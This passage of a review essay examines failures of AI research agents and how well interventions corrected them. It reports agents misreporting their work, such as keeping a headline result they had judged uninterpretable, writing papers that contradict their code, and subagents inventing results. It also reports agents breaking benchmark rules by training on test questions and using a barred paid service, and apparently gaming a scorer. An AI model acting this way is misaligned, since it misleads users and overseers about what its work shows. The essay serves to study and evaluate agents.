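The part at −12.1 was about fluid flowing through a porous material, and it accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. The agent called it "the dominant -12.1" in its log. It tried that part once more, failed, and concluded that it didn't have enough data to do better. It then worked on the part at +0.38, which it had already won, and raised it to +0.79.

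A change in one part's score changes the mean by a sixth of that amount. The table compares what the agent did with some alternatives.

| Step after the fourth attempt | Change in that part's score | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a part already won (what the agent did) | +0.38 to +0.79 | 0.07 |
| Match the reference on the second-worst part | −2.38 to 0 | 0.40 |
| Improve the worst part as much as the fourth attempt had | −12.1 to −8.5 | 0.60 |
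| Match the reference on the worst part | −12.1 to 0 | 2.02 |

The agent's choice raised the mean from −2.03 to −1.96. Matching the reference on the worst part would have raised it almost to zero. Improving the worst part from −12.1 to about −11.7 would have added as much as the agent's choice did. Even a 4% chance of matching the reference there had a slightly higher expected gain than a guaranteed gain of 0.07.

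One failed attempt is weak evidence that the data ruled out further progress on the worst part, since earlier attempts had raised that part from −56.5 to −15.7 and then to −12.1. If the data did rule it out, more work on that part would have been a waste.

That defence doesn't apply to the second-worst part, which stayed at −2.38 through all seven attempts. The agent wrongly recorded this part as a win and treated it as done, so its log showed five wins out of six when it had only four. Its last two attempts changed none of the six scores.

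### How common are narrow exploration and failed backtracking?

The same study counts such failures across all 800 runs, but these counts are less reliable than those for overclaiming. Fei and colleagues report that three patterns make up 27% of the instances in their group for shallow thinking: sticking to a narrow set of hypotheses, searching the literature too thinly and not being sceptical enough. They report thin searching in 54.9% of runs and lack of scepticism in 39.4%. Subtracting these from the total implies that the judge found a narrow set of hypotheses in roughly a quarter of runs.

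Three other patterns concern changing the plan: making small improvements when a bigger change is needed, stopping early, and sticking with a failed approach. Together they make up 11% of the group, or about 390 instances in 800 runs, compared with about 625 instances of overclaiming recorded by the judge.

The judge probably misses many cases of narrow exploration because it leaves so little evidence in a trajectory, so we can't conclude that it is the smaller problem. The four-hour limit on each run may have caused some of the cases the judge did find, since a researcher with four hours has good reason to stay with one idea.

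Fei and colleagues argue that thinking of alternatives depends on the model, and that a scaffold can't repair a failure to do it. The Meta study is some evidence against that, because o3 drafted a wider range of solutions in one scaffold than in another. But the drafts were for Kaggle competitions, where the alternatives are well-known methods and the agent only has to choose among them. Thinking of a rival explanation for a puzzling physics result is harder, and the Meta study didn't test whether a prompt can help with that.

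### The newest models on open problems

The most recent evidence, from October 2026, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems are in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems are exploratory like this one, with no single number to improve.

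The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full description of what the scientist expected. It had to carry out the study and write a paper. Lee and colleagues set no time limit. Whenever the agent ended its session, they restarted it and had it check its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the work complete.

Each submission was graded against a checklist that Claude Opus 5 drafted and the scientists edited. The checklist covers whether the work is honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. A submission is valid only if it passes every item, and none of the 135 submissions from nine agents did. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

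The zero exaggerates the failure, because under the all-or-nothing rule a missing log file is enough to fail a submission. Lee and colleagues also counted how many submissions passed at least 90% of the items for the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra did so on 4 of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 each.

The benchmark also allows a comparison of successive models from the same company on the same problems and in the same scaffold, but the comparison covers only a few months.

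| Model | Items passed for completeness and scientific standard | Papers that passed the honesty check (of 15) | Papers that missed a scientific target (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 11 | 9 |

The newer models produced more complete and more honest papers. They were no better at reaching the scientists' targets for the results, such as beating an existing method, though 15 papers are too few to detect a small improvement. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the scores for its own papers may be somewhat high.

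Lee and colleagues read the trajectories of 64 runs to find out why submissions failed. In 34 (53%), they found insufficient backtracking, which they define as an agent recognising that its work doesn't meet a requirement, then documenting the shortfall or settling for a worse solution instead of trying to fix it. This definition is broader than failing to return to exploration, because it includes agents that left a known fault in place.

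One of their examples does fit the narrower meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the older one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed the target for learning from little data and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. The agent had no deadline and could have tried a different method, but it wrote the paper and listed the failures as limitations.

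Lee and colleagues compared papers that the same agent wrote on different problems and found practically no link between running time and the share of items passed. Harder problems probably take longer and score lower, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

The audit provides less evidence about the newest models. Lee and colleagues write that they drew the 64 runs from 105 submissions by all nine agents, but nine agents on 15 problems would make 135 submissions. Seven agents would make 105, and the paper's list of tested models has only seven names, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. They may have done the audit before adding these two. They also don't break the 34 cases down by model, so the study can't show whether newer models backtrack more often than older ones.

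## Do agents notice their own mistakes and act on them?

In 2026, agents often noticed serious flaws in their own research and reported the conclusion anyway. Fei and colleagues found this in 660 of 800 runs (82.5%), making it the most frequent of their 45 failure patterns. It is unknown how common this was in earlier agents, because each study that describes it covers models from roughly one date. The only evidence on change over time is about a related skill, telling their own successes from their failures. It suggests that agents are still poor at this, even though they now succeed more often.

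### A baseline that never worked

In one run, an agent had to test whether a small, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network. The agent downloaded a real energy dataset and trained its models only on the earlier part. It compared an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, with two generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The smaller additive model beat the LSTM by 22.4%, and the agent presented this as its main result.

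The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had learned almost nothing. Its R², which measures how much better a model is than always predicting the average, was 0.076:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1 and a constant guess scores 0. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical for this kind of forecast. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the winning model's R² was only about 0.44 (1 − 0.924 × 0.776²), so it may have been poor too.

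The agent then reviewed its own paper and wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". But it left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract, where anyone who stopped reading there would take it as the result.

Fei and colleagues say a single line would have fixed this, either by retraining the LSTM or by adding the baseline that the agent's review had asked for, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. That baseline would have shown whether the simple model was any good, but not whether it could beat a working neural network. Retraining might have taken more than a line if the network's design was at fault, but rewriting the abstract would have taken almost no work.

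### Better reviews, same outcome

Four of the 45 patterns describe how agents review their own work. The figures for single models are again out of 100 runs.

| Model | Superficial review | No critical perspective | Missed a fatal flaw | Left a known flaw uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 19 | 49 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 30 | 60 | 82 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36 | 35 | 50 | 84 |
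| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 37 | 73 | 87 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40 | 41 | 61 | 84 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41 | 35 | 77 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 55 | 67 | 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 54 | 65 | 87 |
| All eight | 39.9% | 38.2% | 62.8% | 82.5% |

Opus 4.8 wrote the most careful reviews and missed fatal flaws least often, but it left known flaws uncorrected about as often as most of the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash left known flaws uncorrected least often (last column), perhaps because it noticed fewer of them. However, GPT-5 mini reviewed its work just as superficially and had one of the highest rates.

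The last two columns overlap. In at least 45% of all runs, the agent missed one fatal flaw and found another but left it in place.

In one run, Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a chemical system favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It found an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, compared with exactly 0 in a control. In its review, the agent noted that the control had to give zero because the simulation used identical sets of positions for both forms. It also noted that single energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole and that one simulation run gave the wrong sign. The agent still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the automatic grader gave it full marks.

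### What the 82.5% includes

The agents' instructions probably raised this figure. The last stage of the open-ended tasks was a review, in which the agent had to name the single weakest point and say what evidence would change the verdict. It had no instruction to repair the study, so an agent that followed the instructions for that stage exactly would leave the paper unrevised.

The instructions also biased the judge in the same direction. Under one rule, a flaw counted as a problem if the agent had named it but not fixed it. The judge also normally had to find at least three issues in the review stage, as in the writing stage, although only four patterns are at all common in review.

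Separating a serious flaw from an ordinary limitation also takes judgement. Human researchers routinely publish papers with known limitations they haven't fixed, and Fei and colleagues didn't run their judge on human papers for comparison. The figure also leaves out bugs that agents found and repaired partway through, because repairs didn't count towards any pattern. Sonnet 5, for example, measured how fast a model would train, realised that start-up overhead had distorted the first reading, measured again, and then lowered its estimate after a test on real data.

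Lee and colleagues found much the same behaviour, insufficient backtracking, in about half of the runs they audited. Those agents had no deadline and several rounds to check their work, so neither haste nor a lack of chances to revise explains the failure. The behaviour is therefore common, but its exact frequency depends on how strictly one defines a serious flaw.

### At least fifteen rejections

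In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had at least fifteen rounds to revise, but their separate reviewing agent never recommended acceptance.

It also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made.

| Paper | Human expert's objection | Reviewing agent's final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
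| Personas | The way of measuring traits may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic of a text instead of its wordiness |
| Alarm | A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics don't rule out an advantage |
| Alarm | There is no original positive contribution | The method is off-the-shelf and largely confirms what people already believed |

In the team's advance survey, half of the collaborators expected the agent to review its own work productively. The last review of the alarm paper pointed out its lack of novelty, although several collaborators had predicted that the reviews would criticise details but miss this kind of problem.

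The agents acted on some of the reviewers' criticism. When the first review of the personas paper gave it 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. But when a reviewer questioned the data or the basic method, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents prioritized poorly. The reviews listed the most damaging flaws, such as hand-picked and synthetic data, next to many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Most reviews were also too mild, giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts clearly rejected. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that harsher reviews might have persuaded the agents to change their approach, but this is uncertain because the agents had already kept going in the same direction after a long series of rejections.

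### Judging research and producing it

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that their results point to a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that models judge research better than they produce it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so a developer with a reliable automatic judge of research could use its verdicts as the score and train agents to meet its standard.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the shadow evaluations can't show that the judge is reliable. Both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge would accept a good one, and a program that rejected every paper would have had the same record.

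The overlap with the experts' objections is weak evidence that the reviewer did more than reject everything. A reviewer that lists many objections will match some of the experts' by chance, and most empirical papers are open to complaints about data selection or novelty.

A better test would give the reviewing agent a mix of human and agent papers on the same two questions, without saying who wrote which. If the reviewer rejected all of them, its verdicts would be useless as a training signal. If it ranked the human papers clearly higher, the gap would be more plausible, although two questions would still be a very small sample.

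### Knowing when a task has gone wrong

An agent's confidence in its own answers can also be judged by whether it separates good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton, report that in their reliability tests on standard benchmarks, frontier models remained poor at telling their successes from their failures even as their accuracy rose. This is the most direct evidence on change over time, but they mention it in only one sentence of the shadow-evaluation paper and give no figures there.

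An agent's confidence can be accurate in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and says it is 90% confident about every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it matches the success rate. But it doesn't discriminate between successes and failures, because the agent is equally confident about both. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

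Better accuracy doesn't automatically improve discrimination, which is an agent's ability to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose an older agent solved 50 of 100 tasks, a newer one solved 90, and each was equally confident in all its answers. A user who checked 20 random answers from each would find about ten errors from the older agent and about two from the newer one. The newer agent makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence doesn't help the user find them. If it discriminated perfectly, the user could find all ten by checking the ten answers it was least sure of.

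Self-reviews show less when an agent has to name the weakest point of every paper, because it will name one whether the paper is sound or worthless. Fei and colleagues found almost no cases of agents inventing a flaw, but nearly every study has some real weakness. To know whether to revise, an agent has to recognise which weaknesses undermine the conclusion.

### Details that people would notice

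*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice things that are obvious to a human researcher. Contributors ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students wrote the 82 short tasks in its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, drawing on problems they had run into when using agents for research. The best of 16 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in the very simple Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold, solved 68.3% of the tasks, and the worst solved 51.3%.

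In one task, the agent had to review a manuscript that came with a dataset. The trailing decimal digits of all the experimental results were identical, a strong sign that they were made up. The agent had instructions to give a low score if it found a serious problem. Only Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model in another scaffold, Hermes Agent, made many reasonable criticisms but missed the fabrication, so the model could spot the problem, though not reliably.

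Another task tested whether an agent would avoid proposing research directions that had already been rejected. Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent recognised in its reasoning how the system was filtering its proposals, but then submitted essentially the same idea twice in different words and failed. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the same model proposed a wider range of new ideas and avoided the mistake. The Hermes Agent run looks like a small version of what Fei and colleagues describe, because the agent identified a problem and carried on regardless.

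The overall score is weaker evidence of agents' general ability to notice details. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks where agents were likely to fail, and they describe the tasks as easy for people, but their main results include no human success rate. The tests also rely heavily on matching patterns in the agent's answer, so they can reject a good answer that is worded unexpectedly. Opus 4.7 solved five more tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent than in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models all date from about the same time, so the benchmark can't show whether agents have become more attentive.

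### One missing ability?

Fei and colleagues argue that nearly all the failures they found come from the lack of a "metacognitive loop", the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. In their account, a human researcher compares results with the evidence, revises whatever doesn't hold up, and asks whether the method was sound. They say agents make unsupported claims because they skip the comparison, leave known flaws in place because they don't revise, and take shortcuts because they don't question their methods. These three groups of failures make up 92.1% of the instances recorded.

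That percentage only weakly supports the theory. Careful checking could have caught almost any research mistake, so a loop defined this broadly can explain nearly every failure except a crash. The three groups also contain 38 of the 45 patterns (84%), so they would account for a large majority of the instances even if all patterns were equally common.

Noticing a flaw, acting on it and reporting honestly seem to be at least partly separate skills, since models that were better at one were not clearly better at the others. Opus 4.8 was the best reviewer of its own work, but it left known flaws in place as often as weaker models and overclaimed more than most. GPT-5 mini wrote the most superficial reviews but invented results in only 6 runs. This is not a decisive test, because the judge's quotas may have hidden some of the differences between models.

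The study's design also favours its conclusion, because the team that proposed the theory derived the categories from the trajectories, grouped them by cause and wrote the judge's rules. This is a normal way to develop a classification, but it can't confirm the explanation behind it. To confirm it, an independent team would have to sort the same runs without knowing the theory.

The four self-review patterns are in the group with lower-confidence labels, where the labels matter most. An uncorrected flaw is easier to check than most patterns in the group, because the run's files contain both the review and the conclusion. It is harder to decide how serious the flaw was.

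Fei and colleagues also say that the deficit lies in the model, but they attribute uncorrected flaws partly to the scaffold, because nothing in the system requires the agent to revise its report after a review. They suggest that software could reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. They tested no such intervention and say they don't know whether one would work.

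Other evidence does suggest a broad weakness in learning from mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI progress, in which models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they didn't get better. But a board game is very different from a research project, and poor notes could also explain the lack of improvement.

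Agents also clearly caught and corrected errors in some cases. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances where copies of the agent working on parts of a project invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five and kept them out of the final papers. The alarm agent also found the statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its result.

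These errors had a definite right answer, and correcting them didn't change the project's plan. Fixing the flaws that agents left in the shadow evaluations would have required new data or a new idea. Difficulty replacing a failing plan therefore fits that experiment better than a general inability to check and revise. That difficulty doesn't explain the forecasting run, where the agent could have corrected its abstract in a minute, but nobody had asked that agent to revise its paper after reviewing it.

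## When a failure was targeted directly, did it go away?

Researchers have tried to remove some of these failures by changing a model's training or scaffold, or by giving it new instructions. This worked best where a program could score the agent's work. A short message telling GPT-5.4 to keep working raised its score on one benchmark from 20.2% to 28.2%, and moving the same model to another scaffold nearly doubled its score on CORE-Bench. In the shadow evaluations, where no program could judge the papers, a required exploration period and another model's rewrite of the scaffold changed little. There are only a few such cases, and in some several things changed at once.

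### Training small models out of editing loops

An agent in an editing loop makes one useless change to its code after another until it runs out of turns. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They wanted to make small models better at machine-learning research in general, but the training also affected editing loops.

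GPT-5 acted as the teacher. It proposed 1,000 research topics and wrote tasks for them, each with a starter program to improve and a script that scores any solution. Of these tasks, 555 worked from start to finish. GPT-5 then attempted each one up to 256 times, which produced about 34,000 trajectories. Cai and colleagues kept the best 17,000 and trained the small models to imitate them by minimising

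loss = −Σ log p(GPT-5's next step | the run so far)

Here p is the probability that the small model gives to the step GPT-5 took, and the sum covers every step in a trajectory. The small model learns only by copying GPT-5's steps. Reinforcement learning, which Cai and colleagues name as the natural next step, would reward it for the results of its own attempts.

Each model was tested three times on each of the 13 tasks in MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. The table's second column gives the overall MLGym score, and the third gives the number of runs that produced a valid result. For the smallest model, that number covers only 12 tasks. MLAgentBench is a separate benchmark with different code and scoring.

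| Parameters | MLGym score | Runs with a valid result | MLAgentBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 → 0.963 | 17 → 30 (of 36) | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 → 0.973 | 21 → 38 (of 39) | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 → 0.984 | 29 → 38 (of 39) | 0.126 → 0.420 |

The overall MLGym score rose by 6–9%, but the gains were about 4% when Cai and colleagues retrained the two larger models from other random starting points. The improvement in valid runs is much clearer. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model failed to produce a usable result in nearly half of its runs, and the trained version failed once.

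The untrained models' failed runs mostly ended in editing loops, while the trained models' most often ended because the submitted files didn't match the required format. Cai and colleagues show the shares only in a chart. The two larger models almost always produced something valid, so few of their runs can have failed because of format errors. Format errors should also be easier to fix than editing loops, because a program can detect them before submission, although agents on MLE-bench in 2024 often ignored such a program.

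GPT-5, the teacher model, already avoided editing loops, so the training passed on a skill it had. When frontier models failed on these tasks, they usually submitted a working solution that scored below the starter program. This result shows that developers can fix editing loops in a weak model if a stronger one can demonstrate the right behaviour, but the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from.

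Some of the trained models' scores are suspiciously good. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, the trained model with 8 billion parameters produced a valid result in two of three runs. Its average accuracy was 0.667 with the failed run counted as zero, so both valid runs must have been almost 100% accurate. The trained model with 14 billion parameters had the same average. Even the best specialised image classifiers make some mistakes on this test. The agents may have found the correct labels on the machine, or the scoring script may have a fault. If GPT-5 sometimes took such shortcuts too, selecting its trajectories by score would have kept those shortcuts in the training data. The training could then have partly replaced editing loops with gaming the scorer, and some of the gain in the overall score would not be real.

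Cai and colleagues also dealt with a form of failed backtracking while GPT-5 was building the tasks. When a task crashed, their software chose at random between giving GPT-5 the error message to repair the code and having it rewrite the code from scratch. Always repairing tended to preserve a flawed design, and always restarting threw away useful work. Mixing the two produced noticeably more working tasks, though Cai and colleagues give no figures. In the shadow evaluations, crashes could not trigger a restart, and Opus 4.8 never started over.

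### Telling an agent to keep going

For Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, agents had to train other language models. The agent gets a small model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, along with ten hours on one graphics processor. It has to train the model to do well on a particular test, such as school mathematics or calling software functions correctly. Four small models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average, in which each test has a weight proportional to

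1 / (score of the developer's own trained version − score of the untrained model)

The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' training brought smaller gains. The untrained models score 7.5%, and the versions their developers trained, usually with far more computing power, score 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the agents in the paper, at 23.2%, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort came fourth, at 20.2%.

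GPT-5.4 worked for only about 1.5 of the ten hours, according to WebEdge's *One Sentence Pushed GPT-5.4 to the Top of the AI Leaderboard* (2026), an article on a web agency's blog that relays a post by Bhatnagar. The model's score rose to 28.2% with the added message "You still have time, keep improving", which contained no advice about how to train a model.

The higher score comes from a second-hand report, but the benchmark's own website confirms the procedure. PostTrainBench's *Measuring how well AI agents can post-train language models* defines a "reprompted" run as one where a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. The site added reprompted entries for GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026 and for GPT-5.5 on 29 April, so the newer model also tended to stop early.

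GPT-5.4's eight-point gain in score is more than three times the standard deviation between its repeated runs (2.4 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4 closed 29% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions without the message, and 47% with it. Stopping early had clearly lowered the agent's score a lot, but more than half of the gap remained even with the message.

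The reprompted score isn't comparable with most other leaderboard entries because the normal rules, as described in Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, allow no human interaction. Other agents might also have improved if someone had told them to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April without a reprompting label, so it apparently beat GPT-5.4's 28.2% without help.

Sending a message each time the agent stops also seems to work differently from giving a general instruction at the start. In AutoLab, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with a scaffold that told it to keep optimising than with the standard scaffold.

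Kirgis and colleagues used a similar remedy on an open-ended question in their run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop that restarted the agent also gave it a conference-style review of its draft, written by another copy of the model. The agent spent its whole budget, but its paper still had no new contribution, badly formatted figures, and no appendices. Nobody ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the loop, so the experiment can't show how much the loop improved the paper, if at all.

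### The same model in another scaffold

Nadgir and colleagues' comparisons on CORE-Bench v1.1 show how many failures a change of scaffold can remove, although they were not designed to fix a particular failure. CORE-Agent is a scaffold developed for CORE-Bench, and OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. The last column gives results in Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and in Claude Code for the two Claude models.

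| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 39 tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold (95% confidence interval 36–66%) and 37 with Codex CLI (83–99%). Reasoning effort mattered much less. With Codex CLI, the model solved 36 tasks at the lowest setting tested and 38 at the highest. The other comparisons in the table are less exact because reasoning settings also differed between scaffolds.

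Most of the failures that disappeared were silent errors. Of the 26 failures in CORE-Agent, 21 were wrong answers. The two Claude models account for only seven of the 26, so at least 14 of GPT-5.4's 19 failures there were wrong answers. A silent error can therefore look like a limit of the model's scientific judgement and still go away when the software around the model changes, at least when the published code already contains the correct experiment.

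Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the problem was the combination of that scaffold with GPT-5.4. Other OpenAI models have had similar trouble outside OpenAI's own software. In tests by Rank and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI but 7.7% in OpenCode, which is about what the small models score without any training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The OpenCode results come from single runs, but the difference for the OpenAI model is very large. Kirgis and colleagues first tried GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenClaw for the shadow evaluations, then switched to Opus 4.8 because the OpenAI model couldn't use that scaffold effectively. OpenAI may train its models with its own tools in a way that makes other scaffolds harder to use, but none of these comparisons tests that explanation.

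### Forcing an agent to explore

The shadow evaluations are the main attempt to widen an agent's search on an open-ended question. Kirgis and colleagues first ran pilots on the same questions using Opus 4.8 without reasoning, and the agents chose an approach too quickly. For the two main runs, the team therefore barred the agent from starting to write its paper during the first 48 hours.

The rule let a subagent, another copy of the model, end the period early if it rated the exploration as sufficient. Neither agent changed its basic approach after the first 14 hours. Kirgis and colleagues also report that the agents acknowledged the exploration-time rules early in the run but later ignored them.

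Even a strict version of this rule might have achieved little, because it delayed the writing without requiring the agent to look for new approaches. An agent could have spent all 48 hours testing one idea. The exception also left the decision to a copy of the same model, which may have been just as poor at judging when an idea had been tested fairly. A rule requiring three well-tested approaches would have targeted the failure more directly, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as well tested.

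The main runs also used much more reasoning than the pilots, and this helped. In the pilots, the agents skimmed the literature, finished within a few days and wrote papers that were very hard to understand and too poor to send to the original authors. With extra-high reasoning, the agents reviewed the literature in depth, wrote better and worked closer to the deadline. The same main failures remained, though, including choosing an approach early. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use the highest setting because the agents often timed out in trial runs. No expert graded the pilots, so it is impossible to say how much the extra reasoning improved the papers. Some of the improvement may be due to the exploration rule and other scaffold changes made between the pilots and the main runs.

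More reasoning may also help on verifiable tasks. In Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% at high effort. The high-effort score varied by 3.6 points between runs, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, the pilot results, the full logs and the OpenClaw documentation, and told it to edit the scaffold to prevent the failures from recurring. Fable 5 made broad changes based on single cases and replaced rules throughout the scaffold without a clear pattern. None of its edits seemed to address the main problems. The team noted that the research agents had made the same mistakes, including relying on too little evidence.

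This was one attempt, and Fable 5 may have been a poor choice for it. Kirgis and colleagues write that they could not use it as the research agent because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits could have affected its work on a research scaffold.

Asking the agents to rewrite the finished papers to be more readable didn't solve the writing problem either, and both experts still complained about the prose.

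### Does it matter whether a program can check the result?

The table lists the main interventions, with GPT-5.4's change of scaffold standing for the others of that kind.

| Intervention | Failure | Result | Could a program score the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training small models to imitate GPT-5 | Editing loops | Model with 8 billion parameters got a valid result in 38 of 39 runs, up from 21 | Yes |
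| Moving GPT-5.4 from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI | None in particular | 37 of 39 tasks solved, up from 20 | Yes |
| Telling GPT-5.4 to continue after it stopped | Premature stopping | Score rose from 20.2% to 28.2% | Yes |
| Restarting GPT-5.6 Sol with a review | Premature stopping | Used the whole budget but made no new contribution | No |
| Requiring 48 hours of exploration | Narrow exploration | Agents still committed within hours | No |
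| More reasoning for Opus 4.8 | General quality | Better literature review and writing, same main failures | No |
| Having Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold | Several failures from the pilots | No clear benefit | No |

All three interventions on tasks with automatic scores brought large gains, and none of the four on open-ended tasks led to a good paper. But those four come from one team working on two research questions, and they had a harder standard to meet. An eight-point gain on PostTrainBench counts as a success even though the agent remains far behind the developers' own versions, while a paper that went from terrible to bad would still be rejected. Without a score, the team could easily have missed a modest improvement.

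The interventions also differed in how much control the agent had over when to stop. A person told GPT-5.4 to continue every time it stopped, while a copy of Opus 4.8 could end the exploration period whenever it judged that enough had happened. Nobody has tried an exploration period that the agent can't end.

A rule that a program could easily check doesn't help if no program enforces it. Kirgis and colleagues set a page limit, and both papers exceeded it. In PostTrainBench, most agents acknowledged early on that they must not train on the test questions, but the organisers still flagged violations by many of them. PostTrainBench lists 12 flags in 84 runs for Opus 4.6, the most of any agent, and none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in its run that the rules barred it from generating data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so hours later, after several failed attempts at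 training. The organisers think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. These failures occurred even though the tasks were scored automatically.

Checks can also work inside an open-ended project when there is something definite to check. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the main agents caught the results their subagents had invented.

Fixing a failure seems to depend on reliably detecting it during the run and making the agent respond. Software can detect that an agent has stopped with money left, even if the research question is open-ended, and the loop around GPT-5.6 Sol could restart the agent whenever that happened. It is much harder to detect that an agent has dropped a good idea after a weak test.

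This may explain why more structured exploration has helped on PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several teams have raised scores there by adding structure to the agent's work. One team's system, DataMaster, keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare the training data and records what the agent learned from each. An agent in a system like this can try several branches and use the test score to decide which to develop further. The agent in the alarm project also had several ideas, but it had to judge from its own small experiments which of them deserved a better test.

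## Does a persisting failure show that automating research needs general intelligence?

A persisting failure is only weak evidence that automating research needs general intelligence. Agents would keep failing at open-ended research if they lacked some general ability, but also if nobody had found a cheap way to train them for it. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from a failure that has survived one new generation of models, and the careful studies of open-ended research cover barely more than one. Companies might also be able to automate AI research with agents that are bad at open-ended questions.

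### A list of gaps, with a size for each

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) gives an unusually explicit version of the fixable-gap view. It estimates when a leading AI company would build a "superhuman coder", and it supports *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has engineers, using 5% of the company's computing power.

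Lifland and Jurkovic start from an agent that has reached the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks with automatic scores. They list the gaps that would remain between that agent and a superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median for each gap.

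| Gap | What the agent must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
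| Specialisation | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Close gaps that nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

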